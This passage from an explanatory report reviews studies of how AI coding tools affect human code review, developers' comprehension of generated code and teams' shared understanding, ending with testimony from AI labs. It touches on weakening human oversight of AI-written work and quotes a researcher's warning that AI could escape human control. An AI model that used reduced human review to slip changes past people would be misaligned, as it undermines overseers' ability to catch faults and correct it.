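The first two rows differ because a few projects merge a very large number of requests. Suppose one project has 10 contributors, merges 900 AI-written requests and reviews 60 percent of them, while another has 40 contributors, merges 100 and reviews 90 percent. Counting every request equally gives a review rate of 63 percent. Weighting the projects by contributors gives 84 percent, which is closer to what a typical contributor experiences. In the actual data, weighting by contributors left no consistent gap between AI-written and other requests, so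 the gap in the first row probably comes from a few high-volume projects.

The 42 busy accounts are the main exception to the steady review rates. Their share of merged requests grew from about 5 to 15 percent, while the share of their requests that a person reviewed fell from about half to 20 percent. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone, so some may belong to people running ordinary scripts. In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, people reviewed about 76 percent of all merged requests in early 2024 and 78 percent in June 2026, including those from the busy accounts. Established open-source projects therefore show no overall drop in coverage like the one at the firm He and colleagues studied.

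What did drop was the number of comments per line. By June 2026 it was down to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for AI-written requests and 46 percent for the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output rose 183 percent, from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. Multiplying the two gives

2.83 × 0.36 = 1.02 for AI-written requests, and
2.83 × 0.46 = 1.30 for the others.

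By this estimate, a contributor's code drew about as many comments as before, or up to a third more, even though it had nearly three times as many lines. This would be consistent with reviewers having a roughly fixed amount of attention.

This is only a rough check, because the two figures describe different groups. The rise in output is for 337 people whom Bodkin and colleagues selected for being active in every quarter, and it includes code that nobody merged. The comment rates cover everyone's merged requests, but only those that a person reviewed.

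The last three rows of the table avoid this problem because they all describe the same requests. Comments per reviewed request fell by about a quarter, while the average length of a request rose by 65 percent for those without AI traces and more than doubled for those with them. Comments per line therefore fell mostly because requests got longer, and partly because reviewers left fewer comments on each one.

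A longer change doesn't always need more review comments. Bodkin and colleagues included generated files in their counts, which few people read closely, and automated reviewers may now make some of the comments that people used to make. But if an AI tool has turned a 366-line change into a 772-line one, the reviewer still has about twice as much text to check and more chances to miss something.

The comment rate also halved for requests without AI traces. Some of these probably contain AI-written code that left no trace. Reviewers with longer queues may also have less time for everyone's code, including code written by hand.

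### When is a change reviewed?

On GitHub more broadly, human review of agents' work has apparently become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for pull requests written by people. Teams may have trusted agents too readily at first, then started to treat their work the same way as people's.

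Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn against relying on such trends, because the results can reverse depending on who counts as a reviewer. If the shop's developer tells an agent to write the delivery rule, the agent may open the request under its own account, and she then reads the code and approves it. She could count as an independent reviewer, since the agent wrote the code, or as the author checking her own work. Agarwal and colleagues report that 40.1 percent of agents' requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for requests written by people was 21.5 percent.

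The shop has a human review on record only in the first case, although the same person read the same ten lines in both. The distinction may not matter much for catching a wrong `>`, but it does for spreading knowledge, because no second person has learned how the rule works.

The same ambiguity affects the figures from Bodkin and colleagues, which count a review by anyone other than the account that opened the request. The data from He and colleagues largely avoid it by excluding requests from bot accounts. They may therefore be a better measure of whether a second person looked at the change, but they cover a single company.

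Studies also disagree about how much people discuss agents' code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Each conversation began with a comment on a block of changed code. People exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments when reviewing agents' code than when reviewing human-written code. But Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests, both in total and per changed line.

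Both findings can be true because Zhong and colleagues' data excludes requests approved without comment. If 100 requests from agents lead to 20 conversations averaging 3.4 comments, and 100 requests from people lead to 40 conversations averaging 3 comments, the agents' code has longer conversations but only slightly more than half as many comments in total. The 11.8 percent figure also comes from a small part of the data, since only 6,519 of the conversations had a person reviewing an agent's code.

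### What automated reviewers catch and miss

As human review declines, the quality of automated review matters more. AI agents started more than half (155,397) of the review conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, and almost all of those were about code that a person had written. More than 95 percent of the agents' comments pointed out a possible defect or suggested an improvement to the code. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what a change was for, discussed tests and explained how the project worked.

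Reviewers learn the code and teams share what they know through the questions and explanations in code review. When an agent started a review conversation, 85 to 87 percent of the time it ended after the first comment. The code's author may have fixed the problem without replying, or ignored it. Either way, no one else joined the discussion and learned why the code was written that way.

Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code changes suggested by AI agents and 56.5 percent of those suggested by people. Some of the agents' unadopted suggestions may have been correct, since developers can ignore a correct suggestion because it is trivial or because the same bot has wasted their time before. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 45 percent of respondents said that code authors left AI comments unanswered at least half the time. The agevents' suggestions that developers did adopt were associated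 with larger increases in code size and complexity than those from people.

Adoption rates don't measure how many faults a reviewer failed to mention. The best evidence here on missed faults is opinion from the survey, in which 54 percent of those who answered said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. About a third said that the tools lacked unwritten knowledge of the project that often, and 35 percent said that the comments were inaccurate that often. Inaccurate comments can also lead to new faults. One interviewee described colleagues who introduced a fault by following a plausible but mistaken AI comment.

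Reviewing the shop's code may require unwritten knowledge. An automated reviewer can detect from the ten lines that two functions contain the same rule, but not that `>` is wrong, because "more than 50" is also a sensible rule. It would need the information that the shop promised free delivery from 50 euros. If the author put that promise in the description of the request, an AI tool could compare it with the code, but if it came up only in a meeting, a colleague who was there has a better chance of finding the mistake.

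To measure what reviewers catch, researchers would have to plant known faults in a set of requests and count how many of those faults people and AI tools find. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Newman and colleagues did this. At He and colleagues' firm, 84 percent of requests had an automated review, but that figure doesn't show how many faults the reviews caught.

In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers, 78 percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, perhaps because those with the longest queues were the first to look for help. After relying on AI, 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

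## How well do people understand code that an AI wrote?

Developers understand code that an AI wrote for them slightly less well than code they wrote themselves, but much better than code they have never seen. The loss varies with how they use the tool and is largest among people who leave nearly everything to the AI. There is little direct evidence on how well reviewers understand AI-written code. In a large maintenance experiment, newcomers changed AI-assisted code as easily as other code, but the experiment took place before coding agents were common.

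These results concern people who come to the code at different stages. At the online shop, the developer who asks an AI tool for the ten lines of delivery code has at least decided what to ask for. Her colleague first sees the lines when he reviews them. The developer who moves the rule to its own file a month later may have seen neither the request nor the review.

### Own code, generated code and unseen code

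Oertel, Klünder and Hebig make the most direct comparison in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each solution was a single method, which is a named block of code like the shop's `parcel_fee`.

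Every participant wrote one solution by hand, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. This crossover design compares people with themselves, so differences in skill matter less. Participants didn't know their understanding would be tested, so they had no reason to study the code unusually closely.

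Participants revised their solutions until they passed the researchers' tests. An experimenter then added four faults to each solution, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition, and the participants had to find them. For the third task, they looked for five faults in a ready-made solution.

| | Own code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
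| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, as modelled | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked faults that weren't faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The modelled times adjust for the task, the order and each person's experience, and they give less weight to a few very slow searches. People needed an estimated 22 percent less time per fault in their own code than in generated code. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 38 percent, so there is probably a loss with generated code, but it could be tiny or substantial. The gap between generated and unseen code is much clearer. People who had worked with the chatbot needed about half as long per fault as people new to the code.

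People were both faster and more accurate in their own code, so the difference in time per fault isn't a result of combining speed and accuracy into one score.

Much of the advantage of self-written code seems to come from memory. Participants said they found 59 percent of the faults they caught in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in generated code. For every 100 faults planted in their own code, they found about 52 from memory and 36 by reasoning. In generated code, they found about 27 from memory and 53 by reasoning. People would have found some of the remembered faults by reasoning too, so the split doesn't show that they reasoned worse about their own code. The test came soon after the programming, when memory was fresh, and the gap might be different months later.

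### Ten minutes saved, half a minute lost

Participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to program a task by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chatbot. They saved about ten minutes writing the code but spent half a minute longer searching it for faults. A developer would have to search the generated method about twenty times before the extra time equalled the time saved.

Missed faults can change this calculation. With four faults in each method, participants missed an average of 0.8 in generated code and 0.46 in their own, a difference of 0.34. After one search, the developer who used the chatbot is still 9 minutes 40 seconds ahead. She loses that lead if each missed fault takes more than about 28 minutes to deal with later. If the method contains one fault instead of four, the threshold rises to nearly two hours. An error in a delivery fee might take that long if the shop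 has to find the affected customers and refund them, while an error in a rarely used report might take no time at all.

The calculation applies only to very small tasks. A person can read a single method in one sitting, but a maintainer often has to know how dozens of files depend on one another. Three participants thought they understood generated code about equally well in tasks this small and expected the difference to grow with task size. That is plausible, but Oertel and colleagues didn't test larger tasks.

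The choice of chatbot also limits how far the result generalizes. For data protection reasons, the researchers ran a small 2025 model, Qwen3-32B, on their own hardware, and they switched off its step-by-step reasoning. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials. Participants who did that task with the chatbot often had to work out what was wrong, and probably learned something about the code by doing so. With a stronger model, they might save more time but learn less. Oertel and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that a stronger model writes code that is closer to what developers expect and therefore easier to understand.

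### Four experiments with different tests

Other researchers have measured different kinds of understanding. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, which is ready-made code that other programs can use. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had students add features to an existing web application and then asked them about it. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, also compared people working with and without AI. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested students on a small browser game they had just made.

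| Study | People | With AI | Comparison | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Chat assistant | No AI | 50% with AI, 67% without |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | The same students without it | 48% with Copilot, 52% without, not significant |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 participants | AI assistance | No AI | No major difference |
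| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Coding agent | Chatbot that made them write the code | Much lower with the agent |

The two percentages for Shen and Tamkin's study come from InfoQ (2026). The 17-point gap equals 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average developer without AI did better than about 77 percent of those with it. Developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike the people in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, they learned less without clearly saving time.

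The largest gap was on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them on their own. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment similarly said that their own programming mistakes had taught them where to look for faults later. If that is right, people using a tool that writes correct code on the first attempt get less of the practice they need to notice errors.

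Shen and Tamkin studied learning, but a developer can understand a program she built with a library even if she learned little about the library itself. They did the study through a fellowship program at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious commercial interest in this result. The chat assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Balepur and colleagues tested conditions closer to how people now use AI. Their students had 50 minutes to build a version of tic-tac-toe with 25 squares, where each player places two symbols per turn. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines. The students then answered twelve questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for.

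The agent group scored at least 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot group, which puts the average chatbot user above about 79 percent of agent users. The agent group did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on questions about what would happen if someone changed a piece of code, which are arguably the most important kind for a maintainer. A language model wrote the questions for each student's code, and some may have been poor even though the researchers checked them.

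Both groups used AI, so the comparison also doesn't show how AI itself affects understanding. The agent's users could let it write the code, while the chatbot's users had to write most of it themselves. Together with Oertel and colleagues' result, this suggests that much of the loss of understanding comes from not writing the code.

### Why some studies found no loss

Qiao and colleagues used an application with 3,818 lines of code, and each feature added about 80 more. Somebody else had written roughly 98 percent of the code, whether or not a student used Copilot. Questions about the whole application therefore mostly tested how well students had explored unfamiliar code, and Copilot may have made little difference to that.

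The study could also have missed a real loss. With 15 students whose scores varied widely, a drop of ten percentage points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. All the students worked first without Copilot and then with it. By the second round they had already spent half an hour in the application, so their scores should have risen if nothing else had changed. The scores didn't rise, which could mean that Copilot reduced what they learned, or that they were tired after an hour.

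Copilot clearly improved the students' work. They finished the first part of a feature in about half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automatic tests, up from 4.2.

Results can also vary within a group in ways that the average doesn't show. According to Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major overall difference but identified a group of "AI-steered" developers who performed well only while they had the AI. These developers struggled with comprehension and with applying what they had learned to new tasks.

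### The way people use the tool

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted 24 of them by how they used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
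| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, slightly more than the developers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 percent, so nearly all of the loss was among people who left the thinking to the AI. The group that kept asking the AI for fixes didn't save time either. They were the slowest and scored lowest.

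The best result comes from only two people, so it's weak evidence that generating code first and asking about it afterwards is the best method. The contrast between the two halves is more reliable, and similar patterns appeared in other experiments.

In Balepur and colleagues' study, 25 of the 27 agent users copied the task's requirements into the prompt at least once. On average, they answered 65 percent of the questions about their code correctly. The nine users who at least once translated a requirement into technical terms, for example by naming the page element that should show a message, averaged 74 percent. The two groups overlap, and they scored similarly on a test of prior knowledge.

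Scores also varied with how students accepted the agent's changes. The seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78 percent, and the six who accepted them by just sending the next prompt averaged 62 percent. But the students who accepted changes file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored lower on average than the chatbot users who had written their own code.

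Oertel and colleagues measured reliance on the chatbot by counting how many lines of the final solution came from it and how many words of the prompts came from the task description. People with high values on either measure took longer to find faults, and those with high values on both did worse than the sum of the two effects would predict. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

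Qiao and colleagues split their students by how well they understood the application after using Copilot. The higher-scoring students went from writing code to looking at code an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others, and spent 8 percent of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24 percent. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Shen and Tamkin, whose more successful developers read a lot of explanations. Qiao and colleagues counted looking at suggested code as reading responses, and most of their students used Copilot to produce code rather than explain it. A student can read many suggestions and choose one that works without understanding why it does.

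*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), an earlier experiment with ten students, describes a similar divide. The four strongest students used Copilot selectively, while the weaker ones tended to adopt whole chunks of its code. One of the stronger students still felt that Copilot hadn't necessarily helped their understanding, because it "just kind of gave me the answer".

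None of these researchers assigned people to a way of using AI. Someone who is curious about how code works will probably ask more questions, check more lines and score better with any tool. The patterns fit the idea that active use protects understanding, but they can't show how much careless users would gain by adopting the same habits.

### Working code no longer shows who understands it

A teacher or manager could once take a working program as a sign that its author understood it, because someone who didn't understand a program usually had trouble making it work. AI tools make that sign less reliable.

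In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students who used a chatbot made more accurate games if they had more prior knowledge. Nearly all the students who used an agent made accurate games, but those with less prior knowledge understood their code less well. Once the researchers accounted for prior knowledge and tool, a game's accuracy added almost no information about how well the student understood the code. In a study by Qiao and colleagues, one student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on understanding.

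Working code is still valuable to someone who understands it poorly. Balepur and colleagues gave all their students 20 more minutes to extend their games, this time with only the chatbot. Former agent users did slightly better than the others because they started with better games. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, former agent users did worse, which suggests that weaker understanding made the extension harder. But a better first version is one of the benefits of using the agent, and the adjustment removes it. A team that already has the working code would care more about the unadjusted result, at least for a change this small.

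Developers themselves notice some of the loss in understanding. Of the 33 participants whose ratings Oertel and colleagues could analyze, 12 rated their understanding of their own code higher than that of generated code, 3 rated it lower, and 18 rated both the same. People who rated their understanding higher also found faults faster, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But participants most often rated their understanding of generated code at the maximum of 5, even though they missed a fifth of the faults in it.

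People who know they understand their code less well don't necessarily change what they do. In Balepur and colleagues' study, people who used an agent recognized this loss and still preferred the agent. In Oertel and colleagues' interviews, ten people admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called this "a problem for my future self".

### What reviewers can find

A reviewer did not write the code and usually did not prompt for it either. There is little direct evidence on how many faults reviewers catch in AI-written changes compared with human-written ones.

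Part of an experiment by Oertel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well people understand code that an AI wrote. Participants looked for faults in code they had not seen before, having read only what it should do, which is also how a reviewer starts. An AI had written two of the three unseen solutions, and the third came from a public software library. Participants found two thirds of the faults in this code, and about one in eight of the places they marked had no fault.

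People found 80 percent of the faults in code they had worked on and 67 percent in code they had not seen before. An AI had also written most of the unseen code, so the drop mainly reflects whether people had worked on the code, not who wrote it. Someone reviewing a colleague's handwritten code would face much the same disadvantage.

Real reviewers could do better or worse than two thirds. Unlike the participants, they can run the code and question its author. But the participants knew there were faults to find and had no other requests waiting. Planted faults may also be easier to spot, because they disturb code that used to work. The shop's `>`, by contrast, appeared in both fee functions, so neither line looked out of place.

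*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to show how labeling code as AI-generated changes the way people read it. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organizations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some passages carried a label saying that an AI had generated them, along with the supposed prompt. People had written all the code, and each passage was labeled for some participants but not for others, so any difference in reading came from the label, not the code.

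Participants looked at labeled code for longer. The label raised the time they spent on one six-line passage from about 15 seconds to about 20, and added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, on a more complex 25-line passage. It made almost no difference for very short passages. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, as a sign of how closely people read, and found no change. Many participants said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but the only difference in their eye movements was that they spent more time on it.

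Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't count how many of them people found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more faults, but that was only a correlation.

The label also changed what 12 of the 32 reviewers looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to check the code's style and readability, while those who trusted it less concentrated on its logic. A reviewer who trusts the AI's logic would be less likely to question the `>` in the shop's code.

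One game developer said odd code is harder to judge when an AI wrote it. He assumed that a person who wrote something strangely complex probably had a reason, but he didn't assume the same of an AI. At the shop, the missing discount vouchers might look deliberate in a colleague's code, but not in an AI's.

### What maintainers inherit

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change. The experiment had 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who developed them further without AI.

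The newcomers took about as long with AI-assisted code as with code written without AI, and the quality of their results didn't differ significantly. A further analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was small at most and highly uncertain. In the first phase, people with an AI assistant had finished a median of 31 percent faster, and in this experiment their faster work didn't measurably slow down the next developer or worsen that developer's results.

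The lead researcher works at CodeScene, and the study used CodeScene's metric to score code quality. The completion times don't depend on that metric, and the researchers published their plan in advance, in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024). The plan mentions an earlier experiment with 21 students, in which code written with an AI assistant was about as complex and readable as code written by two people working together.

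This result is compatible with the loss that Oertel and colleagues found. Their participants understood generated code less well than code they had written themselves, but the newcomers in Borg and colleagues' experiment started with code they had neither written nor seen. Borg and colleagues therefore compared how easy the code was to understand, not how well its original developers understood it.

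In a real team, a maintainer can often ask the person who made the change to explain it. Someone who wrote the delivery rule by hand may remember why it leaves out vouchers. But if she accepted it from an AI without asking why, the maintainer has the same readable ten lines and nobody who can explain the omission. Borg and colleagues recruited volunteers from many organizations, so their experiment couldn't measure this loss.

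The researchers also collected their data in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed code or answered questions in a chat, so the first-phase developers probably read and shaped more of their code than developers who hand a whole task to an agent. Each solution added only one feature. In the projects that adopted Cursor, complexity built up over months, and a newcomer who takes over the code after a year of such changes may have a harder time than one who takes over after the first change.

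## How do teams lose their shared understanding of a system?

A team loses its shared understanding of a system when changes arrive faster than anyone learns the reasons for them, and when colleagues stop asking each other about the parts they don't know. This can happen even if every change is sensible and every approval is justified. Most evidence that it is happening comes from developers' own accounts, including some from AI laboratories. These accounts explain the process well but can't show how common it is.

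### How sensible changes add up

Suppose three people at the online shop each know something about the delivery rule. The developer who wrote it knows it leaves out discount vouchers because the sales department asked for that. A colleague knows that the accounting program reads a fee of zero as free delivery. Another, who answers complaints, knows that the shop promised free delivery from exactly 50 euros. None of them knows everything, but each knows whom to ask, so together they can change the rule safely.

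Over the next few months, an AI agent rewrites the link to the accounting program. All the tests pass, so the colleague who knew about the zero approves the change after a quick look. What he knows may now be out of date. Then a new developer asks an AI tool whether vouchers count, and it reads the code and correctly answers that they don't. This saves her colleague an interruption, but she doesn't learn that the sales department asked for the rule, or who could tell her more. Finally, the developer who wrote the rule leaves, and nobody asks her about vouchers because nobody knows there is anything to ask. When the sales department wants vouchers to count for one weekend, no one can say what else the change would affect.

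Transactive memory is psychologists' term for a group's knowledge of who knows what. Storey lists its loss among the signs of cognitive debt, and links it to people relying on their own exchanges with an AI instead of shared practices. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same loss. Small favors between colleagues, such as help with a script, used to create "a little mutual awareness". Now people get that help faster from Claude, without talking to a colleague.

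Storey saw a student team reach this point in an entrepreneurship course she taught. By week eight, simple changes were breaking its product in unexpected places and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She concluded that the lost understanding was the deeper problem. That is her judgment of one team, and the code may also have been messy, so we can't tell from this case which problem did more damage.

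### One feature and three debts

Software engineers have used the term technical debt since the 1990s for the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. Storey adds cognitive debt, which arises when people lose their understanding of a system, and intent debt, which arises when nobody records the goals and reasons behind it.

One feature can create all three. Suppose the shop gives members free delivery on orders of 30 euros or more. An AI agent writes the code, the tests pass, and two developers approve it without discussing it.

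| Debt | What goes wrong at the shop | What it takes to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The agent writes the sum of the prices out again instead of reusing `delivery_fee` | Someone merges the two versions |
| Cognitive | Nobody on the team can say what happens when a member chooses a courier | Someone reads the code and tells the others |
| Intent | The sales department meant the offer as a trial until December, but said so only in a meeting | Someone finds a person who was there and remembers |

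Developers or an AI tool could repair the duplicated code at any time, but the missing reason is harder to replace. The code contains the number 30 but nothing about December, so even a perfect reader could not infer that the offer was a trial. Storey advises teams to record their intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later is sometimes impossible.

She also argues that the debts make each other worse. In January, a new developer finds the members' rule and takes it for a permanent offer. When asked to add a similar offer for students, the developer is afraid to change code she can't fully explain, so she copies the function and edits the copy. The next person has three versions to read and even less idea of why they differ.

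Storey expects that AI may reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two debts grow. The projects that adopted Cursor don't support the first half of this forecast, since their code became lastingly more complex. But the other two debts could grow even if technical debt fell, because the team still wouldn't know about December if an agent removed every duplicate from the shop's code.

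### Competing names for the problem

Researchers use the term "cognitive debt" in different ways. Kosmyna and colleagues used it for reduced mental engagement in individuals who wrote essays with an AI, whereas Storey uses it for a team's loss of understanding over time. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) defines it as the accumulated gap between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding their work requires.

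"Comprehension debt" usually refers to a gap in one developer's understanding, as in the work of Alakmeh and colleagues, but some writers use it for whole teams. Practitioners also use the term "verification debt" when people approve changes they haven't fully read, and "epistemic debt" when people have let an AI do the thinking and can't picture how the program works.

Assessing individuals can give the opposite diagnosis from assessing the team. If the shop's developer returns from leave and doesn't recognize the delivery code, she has a comprehension debt, but the team has no cognitive debt as long as her colleague can explain the code. Conversely, each member of a team may understand their own part well while nobody knows how the parts affect each other. Testing each member on their own code wouldn't reveal this problem.

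Cognitive debt also differs from comprehension lag because it depends on what the work requires. If nobody on the team can explain a script, the team has a comprehension lag. It has hardly any cognitive debt if the shop will delete the script next week, but it does have a debt if the script calculates sales tax and the law is about to change, because someone will have to update it.

### What practitioners report

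Tavantzis, Storey and colleagues collected what practitioners had written about the problem in blogs, company articles and other texts outside academic journals. Between May and September 2026 they found 135 candidate sources, of which 92 passed a first screening. They scored each of these from 0 to 10 on criteria such as the author's expertise and the evidence given, and kept those that scored at least 5. The 76 they kept were 58 articles by practitioners, 11 by companies or vendors, five preprints, an industry report and a technical document.

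The researchers extracted individual statements about a cause, sign, consequence or remedy, gave each a code, and grouped the codes into themes. For example, one author wrote that "accepting AI-generated code is effortless" while understanding it takes work, so deadlines favor accepting it. The researchers coded this as deadline pressure, under the theme of organizational conditions. One researcher coded the first 31 sources, and six coded the rest using the resulting list. Two researchers checked the codes, but the team didn't calculate how often coders agreed, because it regards this kind of analysis as interpretation. Another team might therefore have produced a different list from the same texts.

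According to the sources, teams start to lose their shared understanding through individual habits. Developers accept plausible code without working through it, and they are less wary when the code is polished. Storey, citing the psychologists Shaw and Nave, calls this cognitive surrender. A person who surrenders stops judging the result, unlike someone who leaves spelling to a spell-checker. Shaw and Nave found that people who did this became more confident even when the AI was wrong, which may be why teams don't notice what they no longer understand.

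Tools and organizations also contribute to the loss. AI agents write code faster than a team can absorb it, and they lack the unwritten knowledge that colleagues share. One practitioner points out that a departing engineer leaves notes, messages and memories behind, whereas the context of an AI session is gone when the session ends. Teams can avoid some of this loss by extracting the decisions from their conversations with an agent, as some sources recommend. Practitioners also describe reviewers who skim because there is too much to read, and managers who reward output without a plan for maintaining understanding.

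The clearest sign is a developer who can't explain code that she has merged. One author lists further signs that people can look for in themselves:

- Their reviews get shallower.
- They find it strangely hard to debug a function from six months ago.
- They paste error messages into a chat without first guessing the cause.
- They can't draw the system's structure with any confidence.

Some sources suggest using company records instead, such as the time a team takes to recover from a failure or the share of changes that cause one. One author claims that the debt "eventually appears in reliability metrics". But at the firm that doubled its output per developer, the share of changes that were reverted fell slightly while reviews with comments became rarer, which is a reason for caution. Another author admits that the proposed metrics don't measure human understanding directly.

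Practitioners say the consequences begin when somebody has to change or repair the code. One gives an illustration, not a measurement, in which a ten-minute fix for someone who knows the system becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Others write that engineers avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, that difficult work piles up on the few people who still know the system, and that newcomers learn more slowly because their colleagues can't answer questions. Several mention anxiety, lost skills or a lost sense of craft.

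Tavantzis and colleagues suspect that losing understanding of a system leads to cognitive surrender as well as resulting from it. A developer who no longer understands a system has little choice but to trust the AI's next change, and then she understands even less. The researchers found one author who described getting lost in his own projects this way, but nobody has tested whether this loop is common.

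### Why passing tests don't reveal the loss

Tests compare a program's results with what somebody expected when writing the tests. When the shop's agent adds the members' rule, it might also write a test that checks that a member with a 35-euro order pays nothing for delivery. The test passes in November and still passes in January, when the trial should have ended and the shop is giving away deliveries by mistake.

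The team gets no warning during those months, because customers are happy and nobody needs to touch the code. They discover the gap when the sales department asks why delivery costs have risen. According to Tavantzis and colleagues, this is typical of cognitive debt, which can grow while features ship and tests pass, until a change or an incident requires the missing knowledge. A better test would have helped only if its author had known about December.

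### How far to trust these accounts

The 76 sources can't show how many teams have this problem. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who believed that understanding was being lost. A team that still understands its code has little reason to write about it. They acknowledge that bloggers may be unusually enthusiastic or skeptical about AI, so they don't report how many sources mention each theme.

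The sources also influenced one another. Sixteen of them appeared in March 2026, more than in any other month, just after Storey popularized the term in a blog post. The researchers left out texts that only repeated her position, but an author who has read her post knows what to look for and how to describe it. The researchers also tested their search by checking that it found sources they already considered important, including Storey's posts.

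The accounts show that developers in various settings describe similar experiences, and they give researchers specific causes to test. Newman and colleagues' survey is better evidence of how widespread one sign of lost understanding is. About half of the respondents said that code authors were now more often unable to explain their changes, though the survey covers only one company.

### Testimony from AI laboratories

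Anthropic, which builds AI coding tools and uses them heavily, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It predicts that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, but it also says in the same article that review has already become a new bottleneck.

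Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If writing becomes eight times faster, the change takes three hours instead of ten, and review takes up two thirds of the time instead of a fifth. A manager who wants to go even faster will look for ways to shorten review, which is also when a second person learns about the change.

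Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Automated review helps catch bugs, but engineers don't learn the code when the reviewer reads it for them.

One Anthropic employee describes days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and other days when everything breaks and they realize "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic took this quote from internal discussions and notes that such quotes reflect individual views as of May 2026. Readers can't tell how many colleagues feel the same, or whether the employee was describing a passing mood or a lasting inability to explain the work.

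Daniel Selsam, who joined OpenAI almost five years ago, writes in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are losing both "the ability and the will" to take real responsibility for work that AI models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote the OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who writes that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago but now have to ask another copy of the model to read it.

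The volume of work makes these statements plausible. OpenAI calculates that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. But running time doesn't measure how much the agents produced or how much of it people understood.

Selsam admits that he rarely reads code. He wrote his statement to warn that AI could escape human control, so he had a reason to stress how much researchers have already given up. But the admission is hardly flattering to him, and he has worked on AI for more than fifteen years. He may still understand the purpose and design of his experiments, though he would find it harder to notice if the code did something else.

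### Outages blamed on AI-assisted changes

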